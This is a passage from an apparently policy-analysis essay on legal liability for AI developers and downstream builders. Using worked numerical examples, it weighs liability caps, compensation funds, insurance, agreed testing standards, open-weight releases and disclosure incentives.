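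A cap on the developer's liability can remove its reason to test. Suppose the $400,000 expected harm in the worked case is a 4% chance of a $10 million loss. If the builder tests, the developer's tests reduce the chance from 1.5% to 0.5%. This saves the developer an expected $100,000 without a cap but only $50,000 with a $5 million cap, which is less than the tests cost.

The cap works better if the developer must run the tests to get it. A certified developer would then face $85,000 in costs, made up of $60,000 for tests and $25,000 in expected liability, compared with $110,000 if it tested without a certificate. It would therefore apply for certification and run the tests. The developer's $25,000 gain comes from victims or from whoever else pays for losses above the cap. The cap also gives the developer less reason to do anything the certifying body didn't require. Since a certifier can't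 foresee every useful test, caps should be high. A developer that hid a known problem should lose its protection.

### Compensation funds

A fund can pay the technician without first deciding whether the removal, the compression or the search tool caused the wrong answer. Hilbert describes several American precedents. An excise tax on every vaccine dose finances compensation for injuries, and about 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators contribute to a common fund. Under the Superfund law for cleaning up pollution, each contributor is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposed guarantee schemes for AI based on financial regulation.

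A fund may make careful companies pay for careless ones. If 100 developers share all losses equally, a developer whose tests reduce expected harm by $100,000 saves only $1,000. The fund would need to charge developers more for untested models, or recover money from companies that skipped required tests. Hilbert sees such funds as a complement to fault-based liability, which seems the better use for them. The fund can pay quickly, and a court can decide later whether one of the companies should repay it.

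### Companies that can't pay

The worked case assumes that both companies can pay whatever they owe, but many builders can't. Suppose the builder has only $500,000 in assets and the possible loss is still $10 million. If the developer tests and the builder doesn't, the chance of an accident is 2%. The builder's expected payment is only 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, so it won't spend $30,000 on tests to avoid it. Letting the technician collect from the developer protects her, but doesn't give the builder a stronger reason to test.

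Insurance can help if the law requires builders to carry enough of it and the premium depends on testing. In this example, a builder that skipped the agreed tests would cost the insurer an expected $200,000, while one that ran them would cost it little. The discount for testing would far exceed the $30,000 cost of the tests. A flat premium would discourage testing, because the builder would pay the same whether it tested or not.

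Insurers would find these premiums difficult to set because they have little claims history, and an insurer that covers ten builders using the same model might face ten claims at once. Shavell deliberately leaves the ability to bear risk out of his comparison, but it can't be ignored when losses are large. A well-funded developer may be better able to insure against such losses than ten small builders, even where a builder could prevent some of them more cheaply.

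### Who writes the agreed tests

The company with more bargaining power could abuse the combined rule. A large developer could require 10,000 expert-graded questions before every update, knowing that a company with twenty employees will miss some of them. The developer's defence would then work like the indemnity clauses that the Future of Life Institute wants to ban.

In the worked case, the builder's tests are worth running because they cost $30,000 and reduce expected harm by $150,000. If they cost $200,000, they wouldn't be worth running, and a court shouldn't penalise the builder for skipping them. A standards body could publish basic tests for each industry, and the developer could require more only if it paid for them. Failure to run a test should also count against a company only if the test could have found the fault. For example, a laboratory company that skipped a question about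 incubators shouldn't lose its claim over *Brucella*.

### Open-weight releases and silence

A developer that gives its weights away can't recover expected liability through fees. With ten builders under the combined rule, it would bear $560,000 in testing costs and remaining harm, with no income from the release to cover it. It might then offer the model only as a paid service, and the hospital laboratory company would lose a model it could run inside the hospital. Some releases abandoned for this reason would have been worthwhile, because the benefits to users can exceed the harm even though the developer receives none of them.

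Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility for open models towards the companies that deploy and use them. A reasonable compromise would make developers of free models liable for specific false statements and for known damage they failed to disclose, and make companies that sell products fully liable. This offers less protection than a paying customer should get. Some small builders would bear losses that the developer could have prevented at lower cost, but they would have taken on that risk knowingly.

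If only developers that publish certificates can be liable, a developer's safest course is to publish nothing. In the worked case with one builder, publishing a certificate would cost the developer $110,000 in tests and expected harm, while publishing nothing would cost it nothing. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces liability for responsible developers, but that is true only if the documentation counts in their favor under the law.

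For paid models, the law could do this by making the developer liable whether or not it publishes a certificate, and allowing the agreed-tests defence only to developers that disclose what they removed, what they tested and where the model may be unreliable. A developer that disclosed nothing would then bear the whole loss, and the builder would have no reason to test. Disclosing nothing would cost the developer at least $260,000, compared with $110,000 if it published an honest certificate and agreed tests with the builder.
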